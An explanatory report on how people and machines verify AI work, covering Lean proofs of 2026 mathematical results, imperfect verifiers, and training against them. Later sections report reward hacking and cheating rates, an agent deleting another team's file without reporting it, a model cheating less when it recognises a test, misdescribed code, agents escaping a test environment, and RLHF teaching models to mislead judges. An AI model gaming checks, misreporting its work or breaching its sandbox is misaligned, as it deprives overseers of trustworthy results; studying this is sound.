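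Singer and colleagues averaged the outputs of majority voting and Dawid–Skene, then corrected the probabilities by using some items with known answers to choose a single number that made them all more or less extreme. For majority voting, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 12.0 to 8.5 percentage points across the 39 sets of answers.

A small sample is much less useful for finding rare mistakes. If the crowd is wrong on one item in a thousand, a random sample of 100 will contain no mistakes about 90 per cent of the time. The true answers also have to come from someone who doesn't share the crowd's errors. If the expert who supplies them shares the five workers' wrong belief, the sample will appear to contain about one mistake, as the model predicted, instead of 21.

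## How much can machine-checked proofs settle?

Even a unanimous crowd can be wrong, and an expert who checks its answers may make the same mistake. For some mathematical claims, a mathematician or an AI system can avoid this problem by writing the proof in a formal language and having a program called a proof assistant check every step against fixed rules of logic. In 2026, AI systems wrote such proofs for some of the best-known theorems in mathematics. When a proof passes, the formal statement is almost certainly true, but people still have to judge whether it is the statement they meant.

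### How a proof assistant works

Most of the formal proofs below use a proof assistant called Lean. The author supplies a statement and a proof, both in Lean's language. This short example proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
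  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement that if *a* is twice a whole number *k* and *b* is twice a whole number *m*, then *a* + *b* is twice some whole number *n*. The last three lines are the proof, which uses *k* + *m* as *n*. The word "omega" calls a routine that fills in the remaining arithmetic.

If the proof is correct, Lean accepts it with no errors or warnings. If the author makes the theorem false by changing its conclusion to 4 × *n*, Lean reports an error at the last step. If the author writes "sorry" in place of a proof, Lean warns that the theorem is unproved.

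Lean expands the proof into a much longer chain of elementary steps and passes it to the kernel, a fairly small program that checks each step. Nobody has to trust "omega" or the AI system that wrote the proof, because the kernel rejects any bad step they produce. The proof can also be any length, since checking each step doesn't require understanding the overall argument.

Someone can still cheat in a proof by adding an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The slides *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) state a famous theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, in Lean and skip the proofs with an axiom called "omitted", which makes any statement count as proved. The slides do this openly, but a proof that relied on the same axiom, hidden in a million lines of code, would be worthless. To catch this, Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and checkers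 look for any beyond the three standard ones.

### Checking the results of 2026

The easiest of the year's major results to check was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so the first never sends two different points to the same place.

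Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on X that came from work with the AI model Fable 5, as Monash Lens reports in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Writing *u* for 1 + *xy*, the map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to

(*u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*).

The map sends (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), *u* is −1/2, so the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 and the other two are zero. The map therefore sends both points to the same place. Algebra software can immediately check the only remaining condition, that the determinant is −2 everywhere.

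The mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. Tao also explains that brute force was unlikely to find the map because about 1,300 terms in the determinant could have been non-zero, and all of them had to cancel. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the map with another proof assistant, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an entry dated 20 July, the day of the announcement.

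Other counterexamples take much more work to check. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*. In May 2026, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an OpenAI model disproved this with an infinite family of arrangements that have about *n*^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero. Because the conjecture is about growth, measuring one arrangement cannot disprove it, and a checker has to follow a proof that the pattern continues for ever larger sets of points. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Logical Intelligence reports on its *Aleph Prover* page that its AI system later formalised the proof, rewriting it so that Lean could check it.

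An example could not establish OpenAI's result that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, because half of the claim is that no faster method exists. The argument takes 111 pages, but in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) found that the Lean file containing the statement is short and readable. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside rebuild of the formal proof, which is about 258,000 lines long. Two separately written kernels accepted the proof.

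#### Rechecking old proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians had accepted it since 1995, so formalising it was purely an exercise in verification. According to Anthropic, reviewers took two months to find a critical gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof, and Wiles then spent about a year repairing it. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a formal version in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave them occasional high-level instructions. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, said that the result taught us nothing about mathematics.

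The next large formalisation, of the classification of finite simple groups, did turn up something new. The theorem gives a complete list of these groups, which are basic building blocks of symmetry. Its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors.

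Most of the problems they found in the published work were minor, such as typographical errors and missing conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages. The most serious was in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the proof assumed a certain collection of groups was closed (roughly, that the argument never led outside it), and that the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. Axiom worked with two specialists, Lyons and Solomon, on a new theorem that fills the gap. Experts had let the faulty proof stand for 40 years, though the theorem itself is true, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*.

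#### A proof with no paper

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) notes that the proof came as Lean source code with a four-page note but no paper, so there was no written argument for a referee to read.

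The machine checks were quick. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 files had compiled by that afternoon, and that nanoda, an independently written kernel, went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared full confidence in it. (Mathlib is the main shared library of mathematics in Lean.) They had confirmed four things:

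1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

| Result | What there was to check | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | Three formulas | A short calculation; formal checks the same day |
| Unit distance disproof | A proof about an infinite family | Nine mathematicians, and later Lean |
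| Matrix multiplication exponent | 111 pages; about 258,000 lines of Lean | Two kernels |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | A proof accepted since 1995; 13 million lines | Lean, after 11 days of formalisation |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 15,000 pages; 43.1 million lines | Lean, after 24 days of formalisation |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines and no paper | Several kernels, within about a day |

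### Is AI mainly good at finding counterexamples?

Lucky finds that a quick calculation can confirm, such as the Jacobian map, account for only a minority of AI's successes on well-known open problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) examined the open problems that mathematical papers mention most often. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

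A count of a single large release gives a similar figure. In October OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 78 of the results, or 21 per cent, as counterexamples. The two counts probably overlap, so they are not fully independent. A counterexample can also need a long proof, as the unit distance result did, so the share that anyone could confirm with a quick calculation is probably smaller.

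Most of what AI systems prove therefore needs either expert readers or a formal proof. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three papers within days. Maier reports that the cause was a sign error and that none of the three had been formalised.

### Does the formal statement mean what it should?

A kernel can't tell whether a statement is the one its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Here are two attempts to write it in Lean:

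```lean
∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n = p + q
∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime → q.Prime → n = p + q
```

The first is right. The second uses "if … then" where it needs "and", so it means only that there are numbers *p* and *q* such that, *if* both are prime, they add up to *n*. Taking *p* = 4 satisfies this for every *n*, because 4 isn't prime, so the condition never applies. Lean would accept a one-line proof of the second statement, but that proof would have nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture.

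A slip that makes a formal statement false does less harm than one that makes it trivial, because no proof of a false statement will pass. Trivial statements are easy to prove, so they can make up a larger share of the proofs that pass than of the statements attempted. Suppose an AI system receives 1,000 formal statements, 50 of which are trivial by accident. If it proves all 50 but only a tenth of the other 950, it will produce 145 valid proofs, and about a third of them will prove the wrong thing. The danger is smaller if the system first writes an ordinary proof and then formalises it, as the model behind OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* did, because readers can compare the two.

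Researchers have measured how often translations go wrong, mostly on competition problems and older models. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that a language model translated only 25.3 per cent of such problems perfectly into Isabelle's language. Models have improved greatly since then, but heavily used material also contains errors. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found mismatches between the formal and informal versions of more than half the problems in miniF2F, a standard set for testing AI provers. Neither figure measures the error rate for the research results of 2026. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

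Checking a statement takes far less reading than checking a proof. As noze points out, checking the translation of the ten results in *Ten advances* means reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed. The community put that statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Without these steps, a definition somewhere in the 17 million lines could have changed what the theorem meant.

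The classification theorem is harder to check in this way because its statement depends on many more definitions. A reader has to check that sixteen infinite families and 26 exceptional groups are all formally defined correctly. If one definition were so loose that it covered every simple group, the theorem would be trivial.

Go Check Yourself ruled out a problem of this kind in the matrix multiplication work. One of its theorems implies that any circuit that detects repeated items in a list must exceed a certain size. This would be true but empty if the formal definition of a circuit allowed none that could do the job. The auditors therefore built a working circuit in Lean for every list size the theorem deals with, except a list that contains no bits. (In that case their definition allows no circuits at all, but this is harmless because the theorem is about long lists.)

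A formal statement can also be narrower than the one in the paper, which only someone who reads both would notice. The matrix multiplication paper covers methods that use division, while the Lean version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Maier explains that this makes little difference, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite number systems, removing division doesn't change the exponent. The Lean proof also leaves out the paper's lower bound on the number of multiplications and divisions needed for each size of matrix.

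### Importance and understanding

The circuit theorem was a major result in its own right. Earlier lower limits for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to input length, and this one grows faster. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that nobody at OpenAI had noticed this, and that two outside researchers pointed it out after reading the paper. Go Check Yourself names them as Or Zamir and Ryan Williams. A kernel checks this theorem the same way it checks thousands of routine steps, so people who know the field have to recognise which ones matter.

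They also have to work out why a result is true, which can take much longer than confirming it. Two days after the machine checks on the Riemann proof began, Rubinstein (2026) posted *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page guide written with three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't prove any of them outright. Mathematicians therefore had excellent evidence that the hypothesis was true before they had a complete, readable account of the argument.

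Even the Jacobian counterexample isn't fully understood. Tao explains that it sends three points to the same place because a cubic polynomial with three different roots can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways. But one step of the construction works only because of a coincidence in the algebra, for which Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave a human-written account of OpenAI's faster matrix multiplication method within weeks of its release in October.

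Bessis (2026) opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the purpose of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems alone. Understanding also has practical uses. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's 372 sets of results could use them to do many new things. AI systems might do that work instead, but then people would depend on them both to choose what to prove next and to prove it.

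### Proofs about software

The same method works for computer programs. A programmer writes a specification, an exact description of what the program should do, and proves that the program meets it. Unlike a set of unit tests, the proof covers every possible input.

Writing the specification is often the hard part. For a program that is supposed to find the prime factors of a number, a first attempt might require that the numbers it returns multiply to the original. But a program that returns 8051 when given 8051 meets this requirement. Requiring every returned number to be prime fixes this, and for this task the two conditions are nearly enough. They still allow a program that takes a thousand years or sends a copy of each number to a stranger, so anyone who cares about speed or privacy has to add those requirements to the specification.

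A reader's comment under *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) distinguishes implementing what you wrote down from writing down the right thing. The commenter expects expensive human work to remain concentrated on the second task, in areas such as security policies and financial contracts. Cheap proofs should help a little, because a programmer who finds a mistake in the specification can correct it and have an AI system prove the program against the new version.

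Experience with verified software supports this. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems for coordinating several computers, each with a formal proof of correctness. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that connected the proven parts to the network and the disk. They found none in the logic that the proofs covered.

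An overseer who receives a proven program can therefore read the specification instead of the code, and check what the proof assumes about the program's environment. This saves a lot of work when the specification is much shorter than the program, as it is for factoring. It saves much less for a program like a web browser, because a full specification would also be long, and its mistakes could be as hard to find as those in the code.

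## What happens when an AI is optimised against an imperfect verifier?

Optimising an AI system against a verifier makes the system better at passing the verifier's check. If the verifier is a proof assistant, this is nearly the same as getting better at the task. Most other verifiers accept some wrong answers, and the harder the task, the larger the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Training can make these wrong answers more common.

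### The verifier's law

In 2025 Wei proposed a "verifier's law": the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". The law also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei gives five conditions that make a task suitable for training:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
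3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The verdict closely tracks how good the solution really is.
5. The check can rank solutions to the same problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

Training adjusts a model in many small steps, and a fast, accurate check allows more steps and makes each one better informed. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses and checks on a large scale. One problem it works on is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides one unit long. A computer can quickly confirm that an arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, so the problem meets all five conditions.

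Much of what has happened since fits the law. In 2026 AI systems wrote proofs of famous theorems in a language that a computer can check, while Leike reported that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks during 2025. Wei's own evidence is weaker. Most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them, but hard-to-verify benchmarks rarely become popular, so there are few for comparison.

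AI also still can't solve some tasks that are easy to check. Recovering a picture from its hash meets the first four conditions, since one calculation shows whether a guess is right. But the calculation doesn't show how close a wrong guess was. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail verdicts over many examples to get a graded reward, but that doesn't help if every guess fails. The law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and nobody can be sure in advance which those are.

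AI systems also succeed at tasks that can't be checked quickly. More than half of the mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026 came without a complete Lean proof. Verifiability is therefore a poor guide to what AI can't do. This doesn't refute the law, because skills that a model learns on checkable problems may carry over to others.

### How many accepted answers are correct?

Wei's fourth condition is rarely met in full. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are correct, and a verifier accepts every correct answer but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. It accepts 100 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, so 69 per cent of the accepted answers are correct. On a harder task, where only 10 of the 1,000 answers are correct, that share falls to 17 per cent. Similarly, the unit tests for factoring programs were nearly useless when few of the programs worked.

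In general, let *p* be the system's success rate, *m* the verifier's false-negative rate and *f* its false-positive rate. Correct answers that the verifier accepts make up *p*(1 − *m*) of the total, and wrong answers that it accepts make up (1 − *p*)*f*. Therefore

share of accepted answers that are correct = *p*(1 − *m*) / (*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table gives this share for a verifier that never rejects a correct answer (*m* = 0).

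| Success rate *p* | *f* = 5% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

As tasks get harder and the success rate falls, the verifier's false-positive rate has to fall roughly in proportion for accepted answers to stay equally trustworthy. It may well rise instead, because mistakes on hard tasks can be harder to spot.

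False negatives also lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the verifier in the first example rejected half of the correct answers, that share would drop from 69 to 53 per cent, the same as if its false-positive rate had doubled. But if a verifier has no false positives, which is nearly true of proof assistants, everything it accepts is correct and false negatives only waste time.

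### Why more attempts don't solve the problem

One way to get more out of a model is resampling, which means asking it repeatedly until the verifier accepts an answer. Each attempt is independent and has the same odds of success, so the formula gives the probability that the first accepted answer is correct, however many attempts it takes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that this sets a ceiling on accuracy that more computing cannot raise. With *p* at 10 per cent and *f* at 5 per cent, the ceiling is 69 per cent. A stronger model that is right 75 per cent of the time on its first attempt does better without any verifier.

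Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the ordinary unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge whether programs were correct. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o, no matter how many attempts they made. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor unit tests. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and a faulty program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the ordinary tests contained no decimals. The wrong programs that passed also followed naming and layout rules less often than correct programs did.

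Extra attempts can even do harm. Suppose a model's answers are correct 90 per cent of the time on 80 easy tasks and 1 per cent of the time on 20 hard ones. The verifier again accepts every correct answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −4 and no answer 0, the expected results are as follows.

| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a correct answer | Tasks with a wrong answer accepted | Net value |
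|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.20 | 1.39 | 66.6 |
| 2 | 79.23 | 2.36 | 69.8 |
| 3 | 80.05 | 3.24 | 67.1 |
| No limit | 82.92 | 17.08 | 14.6 |

The model solves almost all the easy tasks in its first two attempts. After that, most attempts go to hard tasks, where an accepted answer is usually wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. When they counted the harm of a wrong answer as four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models they compared. If wrong answers are harmful enough, it is best not to use the model at all.

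The best limit varied between model families, for reasons that Stroebl and colleagues could not identify, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. The exact numbers are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but the ceiling still applies to any model whose verifier accepts some wrong answers.

### Why training is worse than sampling

Training changes which wrong answers a model tends to give, whereas resampling draws from the same range of wrong answers on every attempt. Developers often collect the answers a verifier accepted and train the model to produce more like them. Suppose the model with a 10 per cent success rate is trained this way, using a verifier that always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Suppose also that training works perfectly, so that the new model gives only the kinds of answers the verifier accepted, in the same proportions.

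| Kind of answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 69% |
| Wrong, but accepted | 4.5% | 31% |
| Wrong and rejected | 85.5% | 0% |

The model is now much better, but the verifier accepts every wrong answer the model still gives. The verifier has not changed, yet its false-positive rate on this model has risen from 5 to 100 per cent. A false-positive rate depends on which wrong answers a verifier receives, and training has removed all the ones this verifier could reject.

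A second round of the same training would achieve nothing, because the verifier can no longer distinguish the model's good answers from its bad ones. This may partly explain a result in *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), where language models scored their own answers and then trained on the ones they rated highly. The possible gain fell to about zero within a handful of rounds in both large and small models, and the answers became less varied.

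Graded scores can make the problem worse, because a wrong answer may score higher than a correct one. In one common form of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies an answer's frequency by a factor proportional to exp(score/β), so a smaller β favours high scores more strongly. Suppose that correct answers score 1.0, one kind of wrong answer scores 1.2, and β is 0.1. Each update then makes the wrong answer about 7.4 times as common relative to the correct ones. If the model starts with one such wrong answer for every 1,000 correct ones, it will have about three for every correct one after four updates. Someone who drew ten answers from the original model and kept the best would have drawn this kind of wrong answer at most about 1 per cent of the time. Foldit's players similarly found shapes that scored well but would not fold, and the same can happen when the score comes from human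 approval.

Real training is less tidy than this, and developers can correct a verifier when they notice a problem, but to notice it they need a second check that played no part in the training. Stroebl and colleagues similarly note that if they had used the ordinary unit tests both to choose programs and to measure accuracy in their experiment, they would not have seen the false positives.

### How often do current models cheat?

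Reward hacking on automatic tests is now common. Evaluators measure it by giving models tasks where a shortcut would score well and counting how often the models take it. The AI safety company Gray Swan published one such comparison in December 2026, using 25 scenarios with five repeats of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals in New Gray Swan Safety Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of cases, and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7.

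The scenarios include careless shortcuts as well as tampering with a score. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

Impossible tasks are especially useful for this kind of measurement. Since no correct answer exists, *p* is zero and any answer that passes is a false positive, so evaluators can count the cheats without an answer key. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of safety tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems, and on 20 per cent when instructed not to. Both rates were lower than those of earlier models. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says it has extended its testing to impossible tasks and longer ones, "though it still has limits".

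One of those limits is that a model may recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34 per cent of the time in one test environment, but only 7 per cent when the instructions stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and tested only the change to the instructions that had seemed most telling in an earlier post. If the result holds up, a low cheating rate on a recognisable test may be poor evidence of how the same model behaves in ordinary use.

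The cheating rates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 tied in Gray Swan's comparison, but on peralice's own benchmark Opus cheated about 30 per cent of the time and Fable about 10 per cent. Cheating is hard to verify, too. When an automatic grader flagged some of Fable's answers, peralice first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's explanations seemed honest. On checking more closely, peralice found that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

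Reward hacking also makes benchmark scores weaker evidence for the verifier's law. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software bugs that people have since fixed. In 63 per cent of its successes, the model Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out. Scores dropped sharply once the auditors cut off access to the fixes. A retrieved fix is a false positive for the benchmark, though it may still be correct for a user who wants working software and doesn't mind where the fix came from.

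Cheating on tests can also have effects outside them. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. It also mentions an Anthropic study from August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

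### Checking agents that use computers

Computer-use agents carry out tasks such as booking a table by clicking and typing on websites. Unit tests rarely fit such tasks, so developers often have another AI model judge the agent's work from screenshots and a log of its actions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Universal Verifier and compares it with two established verifiers, WebVoyager and WebJudge. The table gives their error rates on 106 attempts that outside annotators had judged. The last column applies the formula to an agent that succeeds on 10 per cent of its attempts.

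| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | Accepted attempts that really succeeded, if *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 60% | 12% | 14% |
| WebVoyager with a newer AI model | 28% | 18% | 25% |
| WebJudge | 40% | 12% | 20% |
| WebJudge with a newer AI model | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Universal Verifier | 8% | 31% | 49% |

The Universal Verifier had a false-positive rate of 1 per cent on another 140 attempts judged by in-house experts, compared with 45 per cent for the original WebVoyager and 22 per cent for the original WebJudge. However, it rejected 32 per cent of the successful attempts.

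The Universal Verifier uses GPT-5.2, the newer model in the table, so much of the remaining difference must come from the verifier's design. It writes its criteria for the task before it receives the agent's attempt, because a model that writes and applies criteria in one step tends to tailor them to what the agent did. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. In a separate pass, it checks for things the agent did that nobody asked for, such as buying a warranty along with the product.

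A lenient verifier can inflate a benchmark score. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the standard verifier gave the agent Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6 per cent, while the Universal Verifier gave it 37.9 per cent.

The human judgements in this comparison are an imperfect standard. Pairs of outside annotators agreed only moderately about whether an attempt had succeeded, and the Universal Verifier agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. After reading its reasoning, annotators reversed 16.6 per cent of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed failures they had missed, though some may have deferred to the verifier.

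Rosset and colleagues also asked an AI agent to design a verifier. Starting from scratch, without the experts' instructions, the agent reached about 70 per cent of the quality of the experts' verifier in 5 per cent of the time. It could also improve the experts' verifier when it started from that version. The agent was also optimising against an imperfect check, because it was trying to raise its verifier's agreement with the same 140 human verdicts. When it started from scratch, a second AI agent inspected each revision to make sure the first had not copied test examples into the verifier.

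All the attempts that people judged came from Fara-7B, which is older than the Universal Verifier. The error rates therefore don't show how accurate the verifier would be on an agent trained to satisfy it.

### Two opposite gaps

Machine-learning researchers often describe how useful a verifier is with a number called the generation-verification gap, but they calculate it in different ways. Song and colleagues define it as what a verifier adds:

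gap = accuracy after favouring the answers the verifier scores highly − accuracy before.

They also use a relative version, which divides each question's gain by the largest gain possible. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define the gap as what an imperfect verifier loses:

gap = share of questions with at least one correct answer among *K* attempts − share for which the verifier picks a correct one.

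A good verifier makes the first number large and the second small. Here are both numbers for a model with a 10 per cent success rate on every question. The second definition also assumes ten attempts at each question.

| Verifier | Song and colleagues' gap | Saad-Falcon and colleagues' gap |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90 points | 0 points |
| Accepts all correct answers and 5% of wrong ones | 59 points | 11 points |
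| Chooses at random | 0 points | 55 points |

"Shrinking the gap" is therefore good under the second definition but bad under the first. *The Future of Facts* uses a third measure, which compares how often a model answers a factual question correctly with how well it judges a proposed answer. Models learned to recognise new facts before they could state them. When the researchers then trained the models on a changed fact, the models stated the new answer but still accepted the old one as well, so as verifiers they would have passed outdated answers.

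Song and colleagues measured their gap on mathematics questions, with 128 answers to each. The smallest models could answer some of the questions but gained nothing from checking their own work. When one model checked another's answers, the gap grew with the checker's ability and shrank with the ability of the model that gave the answers. The second effect is partly arithmetic, since a model that is right 99 per cent of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues add that such a model's remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle. A verifier that stays the same will therefore tend to add less as the system it checks improves.

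### Combining weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to close their version of the gap by combining 33 imperfect verifiers, which were either reward models or language models acting as judges. Their method, Weaver, turns the verifiers' scores into accept-or-reject votes, drops the least reliable verifiers, and estimates the accuracy of the rest mainly from how often they agree. Weaver is closely related to the Dawid–Skene method for crowd workers, and it needs known answers for only about 1 per cent of the questions. In the tests, Llama 3.3 70B generated 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems, and each method had to pick one.

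| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy | Gap to a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, with no selection | 68.4% | 23.5 points |
| Simple average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% | 22.8 points |
| Majority vote among the answers | 72.2% | 19.7 points |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 4.2 points |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% | 0 points |

The simple average barely beat taking the first answer, because it gave bad verifiers as much weight as good ones. Weighting the verifiers by estimated accuracy closed most of the gap. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the four sets, accuracy rose from 42.9 per cent for the first answer to 72.1 per cent with Weaver.

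Like the Dawid–Skene method, Weaver assumes that the verifiers make independent errors. Each extra verifier helped less than the one before, partly because the verifiers shared biases on hard questions. Weaver performed poorly on a set of competition problems where very few of the model's answers were correct, as we would expect from the formula for accepted answers.

Running so many verifiers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained one small model to imitate their combined verdict. It kept about 98 per cent of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97 per cent less computation for checking. They suggest using Weaver's verdicts to train models as well as to choose among their answers. But Llama had never been trained against Weaver, and such training would reward a model for finding the mistakes that all 33 verifiers share.

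## How well do people check AI work they could not have produced?

People, too, can misjudge AI work, for three reasons. They may lack the skill to recognise a mistake or the time to look for it, or the AI system may have learned to make the kinds of mistakes that people miss. Because training can favour mistakes that get past people, even a judge with enough skill and time to catch ordinary mistakes may accept them.

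### Training a model to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human approval, makes the model's mistakes harder to catch. The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

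Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Groups of three to five people with no time limit set the gold standard for the reading task. A program counted as correct if it passed all the unit tests for its problem, an average of 34.

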